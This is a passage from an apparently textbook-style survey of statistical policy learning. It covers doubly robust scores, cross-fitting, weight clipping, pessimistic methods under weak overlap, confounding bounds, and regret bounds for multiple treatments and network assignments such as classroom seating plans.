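EWM uses neither $\alpha$ nor $\eta$, so it benefits from a favourable margin even if the analyst doesn't know about it. The abstention method needs a value for $p$, but planners can measure it by sending a random sample of the disputed cases to caseworkers, assigning the rest by coin flip, and comparing the average outcomes.

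## Estimated propensity scores and weak overlap

The guarantees so far assume a known propensity score. In observational data the analyst did not assign the treatment, so $e(x)$ has to be estimated. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (2018) justifies using such data on the usual grounds that experiments may be scarce, costly or unethical.

### Plugging in an estimate

Kitagawa and Tetenov study two ways to run EWM without knowing $e(x)$. The first replaces $e(x)$ with an estimate $\hat e(x)$ in the usual scores. The second uses regression to estimate the average outcomes with and without treatment, $\mu_1(x)$ and $\mu_0(x)$, and takes the estimated effect $\hat\mu_1(X_i)-\hat\mu_0(X_i)$ as person $i$'s score. Both methods still choose a policy from $\Pi$, so neither is a plug-in rule.

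Their Theorem 2.5 bounds regret by the slower of two rates: $n^{-1/2}$, and the rate at which the average absolute error in the scores shrinks. To see where the second rate comes from, let $\Gamma_i$ be the true scores and $\hat\Gamma_i$ the estimated ones. Since $\hat\pi$ maximises the total of the estimated scores,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Gamma_i\big(\pi^*(X_i)-\hat\pi(X_i)\big) \;\le\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(\Gamma_i-\hat\Gamma_i)\big(\pi^*(X_i)-\hat\pi(X_i)\big) \;\le\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big|\hat\Gamma_i-\Gamma_i\big|.$$

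So when we judge both policies by the true scores, $\hat\pi$ falls short of $\pi^*$ by at most the average error. The ordinary sampling error adds to this.

If the propensity score is estimated with a correctly specified parametric model, such as a logistic regression with the right variables, the estimation error is of order $n^{-1/2}$ and the regret bound keeps that rate. Flexible estimators converge more slowly. With $d$ covariates and average outcomes that have $s$ derivatives, local polynomial regression estimates the treatment effect with an error of about $n^{-1/(2+d/s)}$, up to logarithmic factors. For $d = 4$ and $s = 3$ the error is about $n^{-0.3}$, so halving the regret bound takes about ten times as many people, compared with four times at the $n^{-1/2}$ rate.

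A margin condition also makes these bounds converge faster. If $\Pi$ contains the first-best policy and $\alpha \le 1$, Kitagawa and Tetenov's Theorem 2.6 raises the estimation rate to the power $1+\alpha$, but it requires controlling the largest error in the sample. In the example, $\alpha = 1$ gives a rate of $n^{-0.6}$, which is still slower than the $n^{-2/3}$ available with a known propensity score.

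Kitagawa and Tetenov have no matching lower bounds for these problems, and the slow rate may come from their proof, which adds up absolute errors even though positive and negative errors partly cancel when the scores are averaged. Manski's cell rules, for instance, estimate the propensity score by the treated share of each cell in the sample and still have regret of order $n^{-1/2}$.

### Doubly robust scores

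Athey and Wager restore the faster rate under fairly general conditions by using both estimates in one score:

$$\hat\Gamma_i = \hat\mu_1(X_i)-\hat\mu_0(X_i) + \frac{D_i-\hat e(X_i)}{\hat e(X_i)\,(1-\hat e(X_i))}\,\big(Y_i-\hat\mu_{D_i}(X_i)\big).$$

The formula goes back to Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao (1994). It corrects the regression's estimate of the effect using the part of the person's outcome that the regression did not predict, divided by the estimated treatment probability.

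Consider the part of the score that estimates the average outcome under treatment, $\hat\mu_1 + D(Y-\hat\mu_1)/\hat e$. For fixed estimates, its average among people with covariates $x$ is $\hat\mu_1 + e(\mu_1-\hat\mu_1)/\hat e$, so its bias is

$$\hat\mu_1+\frac{e}{\hat e}\,(\mu_1-\hat\mu_1)-\mu_1 \;=\; \frac{(\hat\mu_1-\mu_1)\,(\hat e-e)}{\hat e}.$$

The doubly robust estimate has zero bias if either the regression or the propensity score is right, hence the name. If both are slightly wrong, the bias is proportional to the product of their errors. Suppose 60% of people find a job if treated but the regression gives 50%, and the propensity score is 0.4 but is estimated as 0.5. The regression alone is off by 10 percentage points. Inverse-probability weighting alone gives $0.6 \times 0.4/0.5 = 48\%$, which is off by 12. The doubly robust estimate is $0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.1/0.5 = 58\%$, which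 is off by 2.

These scores are also useful in experiments, where the propensity score is known, because even a bad regression doesn't bias them and a good one removes much of the noise. Adding a constant to every outcome can change the EWM policy. These scores largely solve that problem, since they stay the same if the regression's predictions shift by the same constant.

The models can use covariates that the policy is not allowed to use. A law might forbid a programme to select people by race or sex, but if these affected who got the treatment in the data, they belong in $\hat e$ and $\hat\mu$. In their study of a Californian welfare-to-work programme, Athey and Wager use race and sex to compute the scores but leave them out of $\Pi$.

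### Cross-fitting

The bias calculation treated $\hat\mu$ and $\hat e$ as fixed, which is wrong if an analyst fits them to the same people they are used to score. In the extreme case, a regression flexible enough to reproduce every outcome in the sample makes $Y_i-\hat\mu_{D_i}(X_i)$ zero for everyone. The correction then disappears, and each person's score counts the noise in their own outcome as part of the effect.

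Cross-fitting avoids this. The analyst divides the sample into, say, ten folds of equal size. For each fold, the analyst fits both models on the other nine and uses them to score the people in that fold, so nobody's own outcome influences the models behind their score.

Conditional on the other nine folds, the fitted models are fixed functions, so the score $\hat\Gamma(z)$ is a fixed function of outcome, treatment status and covariates. Within the remaining fold, a policy contributes $\hat\Gamma(z)$ where it treats and zero where it does not, so the transfer lemma applies and the dimension is still at most $v$. We can therefore estimate the scores with a random forest or a neural network without making the policy class more complex.

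### Two sources of error

Athey and Wager's proof has two parts. The first bounds the regret of an analyst who somehow knew the true $\mu_1$, $\mu_0$ and $e$. This is the problem that the previous proofs solved, with a different score, and most of it carries over. Let $S = E[\Gamma_i^2]$ be the second moment of the true doubly robust score. The short proof, with the length of the score vector in place of its largest possible length, gives

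$$W^*_\Pi - E\big[W(\hat\pi)\big] \;\le\; 2\sqrt{\frac{2\,S\,v\ln(en/v)}{n}}$$

for every $n \ge v$. Athey and Wager remove the logarithm by chaining, with a distance between policies that weights each person by the square of their score. People with large scores then count for more when two policies disagree about them.

The second part shows that estimated scores do almost as well as true ones for every policy in $\Pi$ at once. Take the treated half of the score again, and write $a = \hat\mu_1-\mu_1$ and $b = 1/\hat e-1/e$ for the errors in the two models. The estimated half minus the true half equals

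$$a\Big(1-\frac De\Big) \;+\; b\,D\,(Y-\mu_1) \;-\; a\,b\,D.$$

The first term averages to zero at every $x$ because a share $e(x)$ of people there are treated, and the second does so by unconfoundedness. Multiplying them by $\pi(X_i)$ and averaging over a fold therefore produces only noise with mean zero. Chaining bounds the largest such average over $\Pi$ by a constant times $\sqrt{v/n}$ times the root mean square of $a$ or $b$. The errors $a$ and $b$ shrink as the sample grows, so these terms become negligible compared with regret of order $\sqrt{v/n}$.

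The third term does not average to zero, but by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

$$\Big|\frac1n\sum_i\pi(X_i)\,D_i\,a(X_i)\,b(X_i)\Big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i a(X_i)^2}\;\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i b(X_i)^2}.$$

The right side does not involve $\pi$, so searching over a large policy class does not increase it. It is smaller than $n^{-1/2}$ if both root mean square errors shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$. In the example with four covariates, if each model's error is of order $n^{-0.3}$, their product is of order $n^{-0.6}$, and regret is again of order $n^{-1/2}$.

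A more accurate propensity model can make up for a less accurate outcome model, and vice versa. Athey and Wager assume mean squared errors that shrink slightly faster than $n^{-\zeta_m}$ for the outcome model and $n^{-\zeta_e}$ for the propensity model, with $\zeta_m+\zeta_e \ge 1$. If caseworkers assigned treatment by a simple written procedure, $\zeta_e$ might be 0.8, and $\zeta_m$ would then only need to be 0.2.

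Athey and Wager stress that other efficient estimators of a single policy's welfare may not work as well for choosing a policy from a class. For example, inverse weighting with a flexibly estimated propensity score can be efficient for one policy, but it is far from obvious that its error stays small across the whole class.

### Upper and lower bounds with the score variance

Their main theorem also requires overlap, noise with light tails and a variance bounded away from zero, and estimates of $\mu$ and $e$ that become accurate at every $x$. It then states that, for all sufficiently large $n$,

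$$W^*_\Pi - E\big[W(\hat\pi)\big] \;\le\; C\,\sqrt{\frac{v\,S^*}{n}\Big(1+\big\lfloor\log_4(S/S^*)\big\rfloor\Big)},$$

where $C$ is a universal constant. To define $S^*$, count a person's score as positive if a policy treats them and negative if it does not. $S^*$ is the smallest variance that this signed score has for any policy in $\Pi$. The rounded logarithm is zero unless $S$ is at least four times $S^*$, which happens only if effects are exceptionally large relative to the noise.

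The gain over a bound in $M/\kappa$ can be large, because $\kappa$ depends only on the most extreme propensity score in the population, while $S$ averages over everyone. Suppose that outcomes have a standard deviation of $0.2M$ around their predicted values and that effects are small. Then $S$ is about $0.04M^2$ times the average of $1/[e(x)(1-e(x))]$. If a fair coin assigns treatment, $\sqrt S$ is $0.4M$ and $M/\kappa$ is $2M$. If 10% of people instead have a 5% chance of treatment and the others have an even chance, $\sqrt S$ rises only to $0.48M$, while $M/\kappa$ rises to $20M$.

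The VC dimension may grow with the sample size like $n^\beta$, provided that $\beta$ is below 1/2 and no larger than either $\zeta_m$ or $\zeta_e$. Under this limit, the error from estimating the scores is of the same order for the whole class as for a single policy. Theorem 2.1, which assumes a known propensity score, allows any growth slower than $n$.

Athey and Wager also prove a lower bound. They let the effects shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, so that they stay comparable to their standard errors, and let outcomes have normal noise with variance $\sigma^2(x)$. $S$ then approaches $E[\sigma^2(X)/(e(X)(1-e(X)))]$. For some distribution of the covariates, no method can have worst-case regret below about

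$$0.33\,\sqrt{\frac{v\,S}{n}}$$

in large samples. The proof again uses $v$ groups with effects of 0.75 standard errors, but it counts the loss from a wrong sign twice. A group with the wrong treatment loses the effect itself, but the proof charges double, which would be right for the difference in welfare between a policy and its opposite. In units of welfare the constant is 0.17, the same as the limit that Kontorovich and Pinelis found for classification. The dependence on $v$, $n$ and $S$ is unaffected, so up to a constant no method can improve on the upper bound in these problems.

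Theorem 2.1 holds at every $n$, but the bound here holds only above a sample size that can be large and that depends on features of the population the analyst does not know. Athey and Wager (2021), in *Supplement to “Policy Learning with Observational Data”*, simulated a harder problem in which policies choose who gets a small increase in a continuous dose, such as a price. If the large-sample theory were accurate, the error in the estimated average effect, divided by its standard error, would have a root mean square of 1. In the easier of two designs, it was 4.6 with 600 people and 2.5 with 16,200. In the harder one, it fell from 8.0 to 5.2. Even so, doubly robust estimation had smaller errors than regression or weighting alone at every sample size, and the learned policies kept improving as the sample grew.

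### Clipping large weights

All these results assume overlap. When some people had almost no chance of one of the treatments, a few huge weights dominate the estimates. Researchers often clip the weights by replacing every treatment probability below some $c$ with $c$, which limits the noise but introduces bias.

If few people have extreme probabilities, the exchange can be a good one. Suppose that $e(X)$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so that $\kappa$ is zero and Theorem 2.1 gives no bound at all. With outcomes between $-M/2$ and $M/2$, clipping shifts the average estimate of any policy's welfare by at most $Mc/2$. It also keeps the second moment of the weighted outcomes below $\tfrac12M^2(1+\ln(1/c))$. The short proof then bounds regret by

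$$Mc + M\sqrt{2\big(1+\ln(1/c)\big)}\;\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(en/v)}{n}}.$$

With $c = 1/\sqrt n$, the bias is of order $1/\sqrt n$, and the whole bound shrinks like $\sqrt{v/n}$ times a logarithmic factor. For 10,000 people and $v = 5$, the bias adds $0.01M$ to the bound and the noise adds $0.31M$.

The result is much worse if one treatment was rare for everybody. Suppose that 1% of people were treated at random, and that 40% of people find a job if treated and 50% if not. Clipping at 5% gives each treated person a weight of 20 instead of 100, so the estimated job rate under treatment averages 8%. This is still below 50%, so EWM correctly treats no one, but only because of how the outcome is coded. If the analyst records a job as 0 and no job as −1, the true average under treatment is −0.6, and clipping turns it into −0.12. The average without treatment stays at −0.5. EWM then chooses to treat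 everyone, and a larger sample makes this mistake more likely.

Clipping pulls the estimate for the rare treatment towards zero, regardless of what zero means on the outcome scale. Doubly robust scores reduce this bias because they pull the estimate towards the regression's prediction instead. By the earlier formula, the bias at a clipped $x$ is the regression's error times $1-e(x)/c$.

### Pessimistic policy learning

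Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, keep the large weights and change what the method maximises. EWM can go wrong because a policy that the data barely cover may look best by chance. They therefore subtract from each policy's estimated welfare a term $R(\pi)$ that reflects how uncertain the estimate is:

$$\hat\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\big\{\widehat W(\pi)-R(\pi)\big\}.$$

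Suppose that $|\widehat W(\pi)-W(\pi)| \le R(\pi)$ for every policy in $\Pi$. Then

$$W(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \widehat W(\hat\pi)-R(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \widehat W(\pi^*)-R(\pi^*) \;\ge\; W(\pi^*)-2R(\pi^*).$$

The first and last steps use the supposition, and the middle one holds because $\hat\pi$ is the maximiser. Regret is at most $2R(\pi^*)$, so the bound depends only on how well the data cover the best policy. The same argument for EWM gives the bound $R(\pi^*)+R(\hat\pi)$, and $\hat\pi$ may be the worst-covered policy in the class. If the data cover the best policy badly, any other policy $\pi$ can replace it in the first argument, and regret is then at most $\pi$'s own regret plus $2R(\pi)$.

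The example with 1% treated shows both the benefit and the drawback. About ten of the 1,000 people were treated. The standard error of estimated welfare is about 0.20 for treating everyone and 0.016 for treating no one. Let $R(\pi)$ be two standard errors, which is 0.40 for treating everyone and 0.03 for treating no one. The table gives the share of samples in which each method treats everyone, when 50% of people find a job without treatment.

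| Share who find a job if treated | EWM treats everyone | Pessimistic method treats everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 29% | 2% |
| 60% | 63% | 15% |

Pessimism almost eliminates the error when treatment is harmful, because the data cover the best policy well. When treatment helps, the data cover the best policy poorly, and pessimism usually fails to select it. The method therefore favours whatever was common practice when the data were collected. This may suit a hospital that wants to avoid harm, but it makes the method poor at discovering that a rarely used treatment works.

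### An inequality without a largest weight

To use the method, the analyst needs an $R(\pi)$ that covers the error of every policy at once. The usual tool for errors that depend on variance is Bernstein's inequality, whose empirical version bounds the error of an average by a multiple of the estimated standard error plus a term proportional to the largest possible value divided by $n$. With inverse-probability weights, the largest value can be arbitrarily big, so the second term makes the bound useless.

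Jin and colleagues prove a generalised version that has no such term. Let $q_\pi(x)$ be the probability that a person with covariates $x$ received in the data what $\pi$ would give them, which is $e(x)$ or $1-e(x)$. With outcomes between 0 and 1, they define

$$V_s = \frac1n\Big(\sum_{i:\,D_i=\pi(X_i)}\frac1{q_\pi(X_i)^2}\Big)^{1/2},\qquad V_p = \frac1n\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n\frac1{q_\pi(X_i)}\Big)^{1/2},\qquad V_h = \frac1n\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n\frac1{q_\pi(X_i)^3}\Big)^{1/4},$$

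and let $V(\pi)$ be the largest of the three. For two treatments, their theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\big|\widehat W(\pi)-W(\pi)\big| \;\le\; \beta\,V(\pi)\quad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi,\qquad \beta = 10\sqrt{2\big(v\ln(4n)+\ln(16/\delta)\big)}.$$

The proof of Massart's lemma already used the idea behind it. A sum of fixed numbers with random signs, divided by the square root of the sum of their squares, is sub-Gaussian however large the numbers are. Dividing the error by its estimated size in this way, called self-normalisation, removes the need to limit the largest weight. Covering all the treatment patterns that $\Pi$ can produce adds a factor of order $\sqrt{v\ln n}$. $V_s$ describes the spread of the observed weights, and $V_p$ describes the spread expected given the covariates. $V_h$ allows for chance variation in $V_s$ and is usually small.

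If the best policy's choices had probability at least $C_*$ for everyone in the data, regret is at most of order $\sqrt{v\ln n/(C_*n)}$. Jin and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee regret below $0.12\sqrt{v/(C_*n)}$ in all such problems once $n$ is at least $v/(1.5\,C_*)$, so the rates match up to a factor of $\sqrt{\ln n}$.

The constants matter more here than in EWM because they affect which policy the method chooses. In the example with ten treated people, setting $v = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$ gives $\beta = 53$. The formula then subtracts about 17 from the estimate for treating everyone and 1.7 from the estimate for the other policy, although welfare cannot exceed 1. The method could choose to treat everyone only if more than 150 treated people found jobs, but only about ten people were treated. Jin and colleagues suggest choosing $\beta$ by cross-validation, but their theorem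 does not cover that choice.

$R(\pi)$ also makes computation harder, because it is a square root of a sum and does not split into the one score per person that software for policy trees requires. Jin and colleagues drop the small term $V_h$ and replace each square root with its tangent line at the current policy, which makes the objective a sum again. They maximise it, move the tangent to the new policy, and repeat until the policy stops changing. The final policy may be only locally optimal.

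The method also needs known propensities. If a treatment was very rare, its propensity has to be estimated from few cases, and a small error in a tiny probability greatly changes the weight. Jin and colleagues leave the combination of unknown propensities and weak overlap as an open problem.

### Data from adaptive experiments

Weak overlap is common in adaptive experiments, which assign more people to the treatment that seems to work best. Thompson sampling, for example, assigns each treatment with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. A treatment that starts badly may soon have almost no chance of being assigned.

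When an algorithm sets propensity scores using earlier people's outcomes, the observations are no longer independent. The treatment-effect scores are still unbiased because the algorithm fixes person $t$'s treatment probability before drawing that person's treatment. Conditional on everything that happened earlier, the average score at $x$ is still $\tau(x)$. The outcome model must be fitted only on earlier people, which replaces the cross-fitting used with other data. Symmetrisation needs a new argument, because swapping one person for another would change the treatment probabilities of everyone who came later. Jin and colleagues use a version that follows the tree of possible histories.

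Earlier results for EWM in this setting assume that every treatment keeps a probability of at least a constant times $t^{-\lambda}$ for person $t$. Regret is then of order $\sqrt{v/n^{1-\lambda}}$. For the pessimistic method, only the best policy's choices need such a floor. If their probabilities fall no faster than $t^{-\gamma}$, then $V_p$ is at most of order

$$\frac1n\Big(\sum_{t=1}^n t^{\gamma}\Big)^{1/2} \approx \frac{n^{-(1-\gamma)/2}}{\sqrt{1+\gamma}},$$

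and regret is of order $\sqrt{v/n^{1-\gamma}}$ up to logarithms, with a lower bound at the same rate. The difference is considerable when the experiment worked. If the best policy's choices kept a constant probability while others faded like $t^{-1/2}$, the pessimistic bound shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ and the bound for EWM like $n^{-1/4}$. If the experiment abandoned the right treatment early by mistake, $\gamma$ is large and neither method has a useful guarantee.

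An analyst can't estimate these probabilities from a single run without strong assumptions. Whoever ran the algorithm usually knows them, so they should be stored with the data.

### Unobserved confounding

Every method above relies on unconfoundedness. Where it fails, even perfect estimates of $e$, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ can give the wrong welfare.

An instrument, a variable that affects outcomes only through who gets treated, can sometimes help. One example is a lottery for places that some winners turn down. Athey and Wager extend their scores and regret bound to this case. The weights contain the inverse of the instrument's effect on take-up, so if winning raises take-up by only 10 percentage points, this multiplies them by ten. That resembles weak overlap, and the theorem rules out instruments whose effect on take-up is close to zero. It also assumes that people who respond to the lottery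 have the same average treatment effect as others with the same covariates. In a simulation where the treatment effect jumps between −0.5 and 0.5, the learned trees improved abruptly between sample sizes of 2,000 and 4,000, as they began to detect the jumps.

Without an instrument, the data determine only a range for the welfare of each policy. Kitagawa and Tetenov left open how to extend EWM to this case. With no further assumptions, the range is too wide to be useful. If outcomes lie between 0 and $M$, the possible values of $\tau(x)$ always span an interval of length $M$ that includes zero, because one of each person's potential outcomes is missing. The analyst therefore has to assume some limit on the confounding.

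One such limit is that, among people with the same covariates, knowing one of a person's potential outcomes would change the odds that they were treated by a factor of at most $\Lambda$. Suppose that half of a group was treated, and that 60% of the treated and 40% of the untreated found jobs. By Bayes' rule, if a share $p$ of the treated found jobs, the share of the untreated who would have done so with treatment is at least

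$$\max\Big\{\frac p\Lambda,\;1-\Lambda(1-p)\Big\}.$$

For $\Lambda = 1.5$ this is 40%, so if everyone were treated the job rate could be as low as 50%. The corresponding calculation for the untreated outcome shows that the job rate could be as high as 50% if no one were treated. Confounding of this strength is therefore just enough to explain the whole 20-percentage-point gap. For $\Lambda = 1.2$, the effect is at least 12 percentage points.

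The planner can then maximise either the lowest possible welfare or the lowest possible improvement over an existing policy. These criteria can favour different policies. With $\Lambda = 2$, the job rate could be as low as 45% if everyone is treated and 30% if no one is, so the first criterion favours treatment. But treatment could also lower the job rate by 10 points, so a planner who currently treats no one and uses the second criterion would change nothing. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* studies the second criterion, while *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* considers both and bounds regret in large samples.

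A bound of order $\sqrt{v/n}$ still holds because the worst case applies separately at each $x$. A policy's lowest welfare is then the average over $x$ of one fixed function where the policy treats and another where it does not, so the transfer lemma applies as before. If the analyst can estimate these functions well enough, the lowest welfare of the learned policy approaches the best that any policy in $\Pi$ can guarantee. But regret in actual welfare may not shrink to zero. With $\Lambda = 1.5$, the true effect in the example could be anywhere between 0 and 33 points, and a larger sample does not narrow that range.

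## Several treatments and other welfare criteria

Most agencies can offer more than one kind of help, and many care about who gains as well as the average gain. EWM can handle both situations by still picking the policy with the highest estimated welfare. The regret proofs need some additions, but the rate stays at $1/\sqrt n$ in most cases.

### Natarajan dimension

With several treatments, a policy assigns each person one of $k$ actions, such as no help, job-search help or a full course. Let $e_a(x)$ be the probability that a person with covariates $x$ received action $a$ in the data. Overlap now requires every $e_a(x)$ to be at least $\kappa$.

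With several treatments, VC dimension does not apply directly, because a single set of treated people does not describe a policy. The usual replacement is the Natarajan dimension $d_N$, introduced by Balas Natarajan, which is the size of the largest set of points that the policy class shatters. Here, a class shatters a set if we can choose two different actions $a_i$ and $b_i$ for each point so that, for every subset, some policy in the class assigns $a_i$ to the points in the subset and $b_i$ to the others. With two actions, $d_N$ equals the VC dimension.

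For example, suppose an agency gives a course to people with less than $s$ years of schooling, job-search help to those with at least $s$ but less than $t$, and nothing to the rest. Take one applicant with 10 years of schooling and another with 14. Name "course" and "job-search help" for the first applicant, and "job-search help" and "nothing" for the second. All four combinations are possible:

| $s$ | $t$ | Applicant with 10 years | Applicant with 14 years |
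|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 16 | course | job-search help |
| 12 | 12 | course | nothing |
| 8 | 16 | job-search help | job-search help |
| 8 | 12 | job-search help | nothing |

So $d_N$ is at least 2. It cannot be 3, because under these rules an applicant with more schooling never gets more help. If we order the applicants by schooling, the less generous of one applicant's two actions must therefore be at least as generous as either action of the next. Three applicants would need four levels of help, but the agency has only three. With $k$ levels, the same argument gives $d_N = k-1$.

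David Haussler and Philip Long extended the Sauer–Shelah lemma to this setting. On $n \ge d_N$ points, a class can produce at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d_N}\binom ni\binom k2^{i} \;\le\; \left(\frac{e\,n\,k(k-1)}{2\,d_N}\right)^{d_N}$$

different assignments. The short proof of the upper bound needs nothing more than such a count, so if the propensities are known,

$$W^*_\Pi-E\big[W(\hat\pi)\big] \;\le\; \frac M\kappa\sqrt{\frac{2\,d_N}{n}\,\ln\frac{e\,n\,k(k-1)}{2\,d_N}}.$$

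For 1,000 people split evenly between the three levels of help, this is $0.55M$, compared with $0.25M$ for a single cut-off in a two-arm experiment of the same size.

With several treatments, the transfer lemma no longer holds exactly, because the welfare functions can have a larger VC-subgraph dimension than the policy class's Natarajan dimension. Suppose an agency serves two towns and has four policies: do nothing, run programme A in the first town only, run B in the second only, or run C in both. The Natarajan dimension is 1, because shattering both towns would require two different actions in each town, each used there by two of the four policies, and only "nothing" is used that often. But if the three programmes work equally well, the four policies help neither town, only the first, only the second, or both, so their welfare functions shatter two points. The Haussler–Long count still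 implies that the welfare functions have VC-subgraph dimension at most of order $d_N\ln k$.

### The Hamming entropy integral

Zhou, Athey and Wager (2018), in *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning*, work with covering numbers instead of a combinatorial dimension. The Hamming distance between two policies is still the share of points on which they disagree, whatever the actions are. Let $N_H(\varepsilon,\Pi)$ be the largest covering number at radius $\varepsilon$ over all finite sets of points. Their measure of complexity is the entropy integral

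$$J(\Pi) = \int_0^1\sqrt{\ln N_H(\varepsilon^2,\Pi)}\;d\varepsilon.$$

They require $\ln N_H(\varepsilon,\Pi)$ to grow more slowly than $(1/\varepsilon)^\omega$ for some $\omega<1/2$. For a fixed number of actions, this is equivalent to requiring finite $d_N$, although it looks looser. If $d_N$ were infinite, $\ln N_H$ would grow at least as fast as $1/\varepsilon$, by the same argument as for two actions.

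Their method gives each person one doubly robust, cross-fitted score $\Gamma_a$ for every action $a$ and picks the policy with the highest total. For each action, the mean squared errors of the outcome and propensity models must have a product that shrinks faster than $1/n$. Then for all sufficiently large $n$, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, regret is at most

$$\Big(76.9\,J(\Pi)+615.5+\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{V_*}{n}},\qquad V_*=\sup_{\pi,\pi'\in\Pi}E\Big[\big(\Gamma_{\pi(X)}-\Gamma_{\pi'(X)}\big)^2\Big].$$

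The published theorem has 435.2 instead of 615.5 because the last step of the proof drops a factor of $\sqrt2$. For two actions, Zhou and colleagues show that $J(\Pi) \le 2.5\sqrt v$, which recovers the rate $\sqrt{v/n}$. The constants are too large for the bound to be useful in most studies. If a fair coin assigns treatment, $v = 5$, treatment has no effect and outcomes have a standard deviation of $0.2M$, the bound drops below $M$ only when the sample reaches about 176,000 people.

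Using $V_*$ matters more as the number of actions grows. Suppose an experiment has ten equally large arms, no treatment effects, and outcomes with variance $\sigma^2$. Only two of the ten scores enter each comparison between policies, so $V_* = 20\sigma^2$. A cruder analysis that sums the squares of all ten scores would use at least $200\sigma^2$ instead, which makes the regret bound more than three times as large.

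The random-points argument that bounded covering numbers for two actions also works here, with the Haussler–Long count replacing the Sauer–Shelah lemma. It shows that $\ln N_H(\varepsilon,\Pi)$ is at most about $2d_N\ln(ek^2/\varepsilon)$, so $J(\Pi)$ is at most of order $\sqrt{d_N\ln k}$.

*Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives a different bound, in which $J(\Pi)$ is at most of order $d_N$ times the logarithm of the number of covariates. Because this bound has no square root, it would leave a wide gap between the paper's upper bound on regret, of order $J(\Pi)/\sqrt n$, and its lower bound, of order $\sqrt{d_N/n}$. With $\sqrt{d_N\ln k}$ as the bound on $J(\Pi)$, the two differ only by a factor of $\sqrt{\ln k}$.

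For ordinary welfare, the hard populations from the two-action lower bound can be reused. Put equal shares of people at $d_N$ points that the class shatters. At each point let $b_i$ always give the outcome 0, let $a_i$ be slightly better or slightly worse on average, and let every other action give the worst possible outcome. Choosing a policy again means guessing $d_N$ signs, but in an experiment with $k$ equal arms only one person in $k$ provides information about each sign. The earlier calculation then shows that no method can have worst-case regret below

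$$0.03\,M\sqrt{\frac{k\,d_N}{n}}\qquad\text{for } n\ge 8k\,d_N.$$

In such an experiment $V_*$ is at most of order $kM^2$, so the upper bound of Zhou and colleagues has the same order apart from a factor of $\sqrt{\ln k}$. For the ordered levels of help, $d_N = k-1$, so keeping the same guarantee with twice as many levels requires roughly four times as many people.

Zhou and colleagues stress that for decision trees, $J(\Pi)$ depends on the number of actions $k$ only through $\sqrt{\ln k}$. For trees with $2^L$ leaves, allowing $k$ actions adds a term of order $2^L\ln k$ to the earlier bound on the logarithm of the covering number. But $V_*$ still grows with $k$ because each arm gets fewer people. In the example with no effects, going from two equally sized arms to ten multiplies $\sqrt{V_*}$ by 2.2.

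### Choosing for a whole group at once

Some decisions concern a group and cannot be split into one decision per person. *Policy Learning with Network-Shaping Assignments* (Chen and You, 2026) studies a teacher's choice of seating plan. Sitting together can turn two students into friends, and friendships can affect achievement. An observation is a classroom, and an action is a complete seating plan. Twenty students can be paired as deskmates in 654,729,075 ways.

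Chen and You give each plan $a$ in classroom $h$ a score $\theta\cdot\varphi(h,a)$, where $\varphi$ lists $m$ features of the plan, such as how many deskmates were already friends. Each policy uses the plan with the highest score, and the policy class contains one policy for each weight vector $\theta$. To bound the sampling error, they need the VC-subgraph dimension of the functions that map each classroom to its expected outcome under the chosen plan.

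Fix $n$ classrooms, each with at most $K$ feasible plans, and let $\theta$ vary. The choice in a classroom can change only where two plans tie, that is, where

$$\theta\cdot\big[\varphi(h,a)-\varphi(h,a')\big]=0.$$

Each such equation describes a hyperplane in the $m$-dimensional space of weights, and there are at most $H = nK(K-1)/2$ of them. The hyperplanes cut the space into faces, which are the open regions between them and the lower-dimensional pieces where some plans tie. Every $\theta$ in a face gives the same ranking of plans in each classroom, and a fixed rule breaks ties, so every $\theta$ in a face also gives the same choice of plans. The number of different assignments of plans to the $n$ classrooms that the weights can produce is therefore at most the number of faces.

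To count faces, add the hyperplanes one at a time. A new hyperplane adds at most two faces for each face that the old hyperplanes cut on it. By induction, when $H \ge m$, the total is at most

$$\sum_{j=0}^{m}2^j\binom Hj \;\le\; \left(\frac{e\,n\,K^2}{m}\right)^{m}.$$

Two features and one classroom with three plans give three lines through the origin. These lines divide the plane into six wedges, six rays and the origin, for a total of 13 faces, below the sum's upper bound of 19.

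To shatter $n$ classrooms, the functions must produce $2^n$ patterns, so $2^n$ cannot exceed this count. The number of classrooms they can shatter is therefore at most a constant times $m\ln(eK)$, and the sampling part of regret is of order $\sqrt{m\ln(eK)/n}$. The number of plans enters only through a logarithm. With twenty students there are 655 million plans, but $\sqrt{\ln(eK)}$ is only 4.6.

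The bound is still loose for Chen and You's data from 182 Hungarian classrooms. With three features and twenty students, it allows a dimension of 198, more than the number of classrooms. For the rule that maximises friendships, however, they search only 66 weight vectors, and 66 policies cannot shatter more than six classrooms. Modelling error is probably a bigger problem. Few seating plans recur, so instead of relying on overlap, Chen and You model how friendships form and how they affect outcomes. Each model's error enters the regret bound directly, whereas doubly robust scores tolerate more error because the errors of their two models are multiplied together.

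Ananth (2026), in *Optimal Treatment Assignment Rules on Networked Populations*, reaches nearly the same count through Natarajan dimension. The planner distributes at most $B$ treatments among the $n_0$ households of a target village, using results from an experiment in a pilot village with $n_1$ households. Treating one household can affect its neighbours, as with bed-nets when mosquitoes carry malaria between houses. A policy maps the whole village to a list of households to treat.

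Rules that maximise a score with $m$ features have $d_N \le m$. If such a rule picks $a$ over $b$, then $\theta\cdot[\varphi(h,a)-\varphi(h,b)]$ cannot be negative. Natarajan shattering therefore requires half-spaces through the origin to split the difference vectors in every possible way, which is possible for at most $m$ vectors in $m$ dimensions. Substituting $d_N = m$ and $k = K$ into the Haussler–Long count gives half of Chen and You's bracketed expression.

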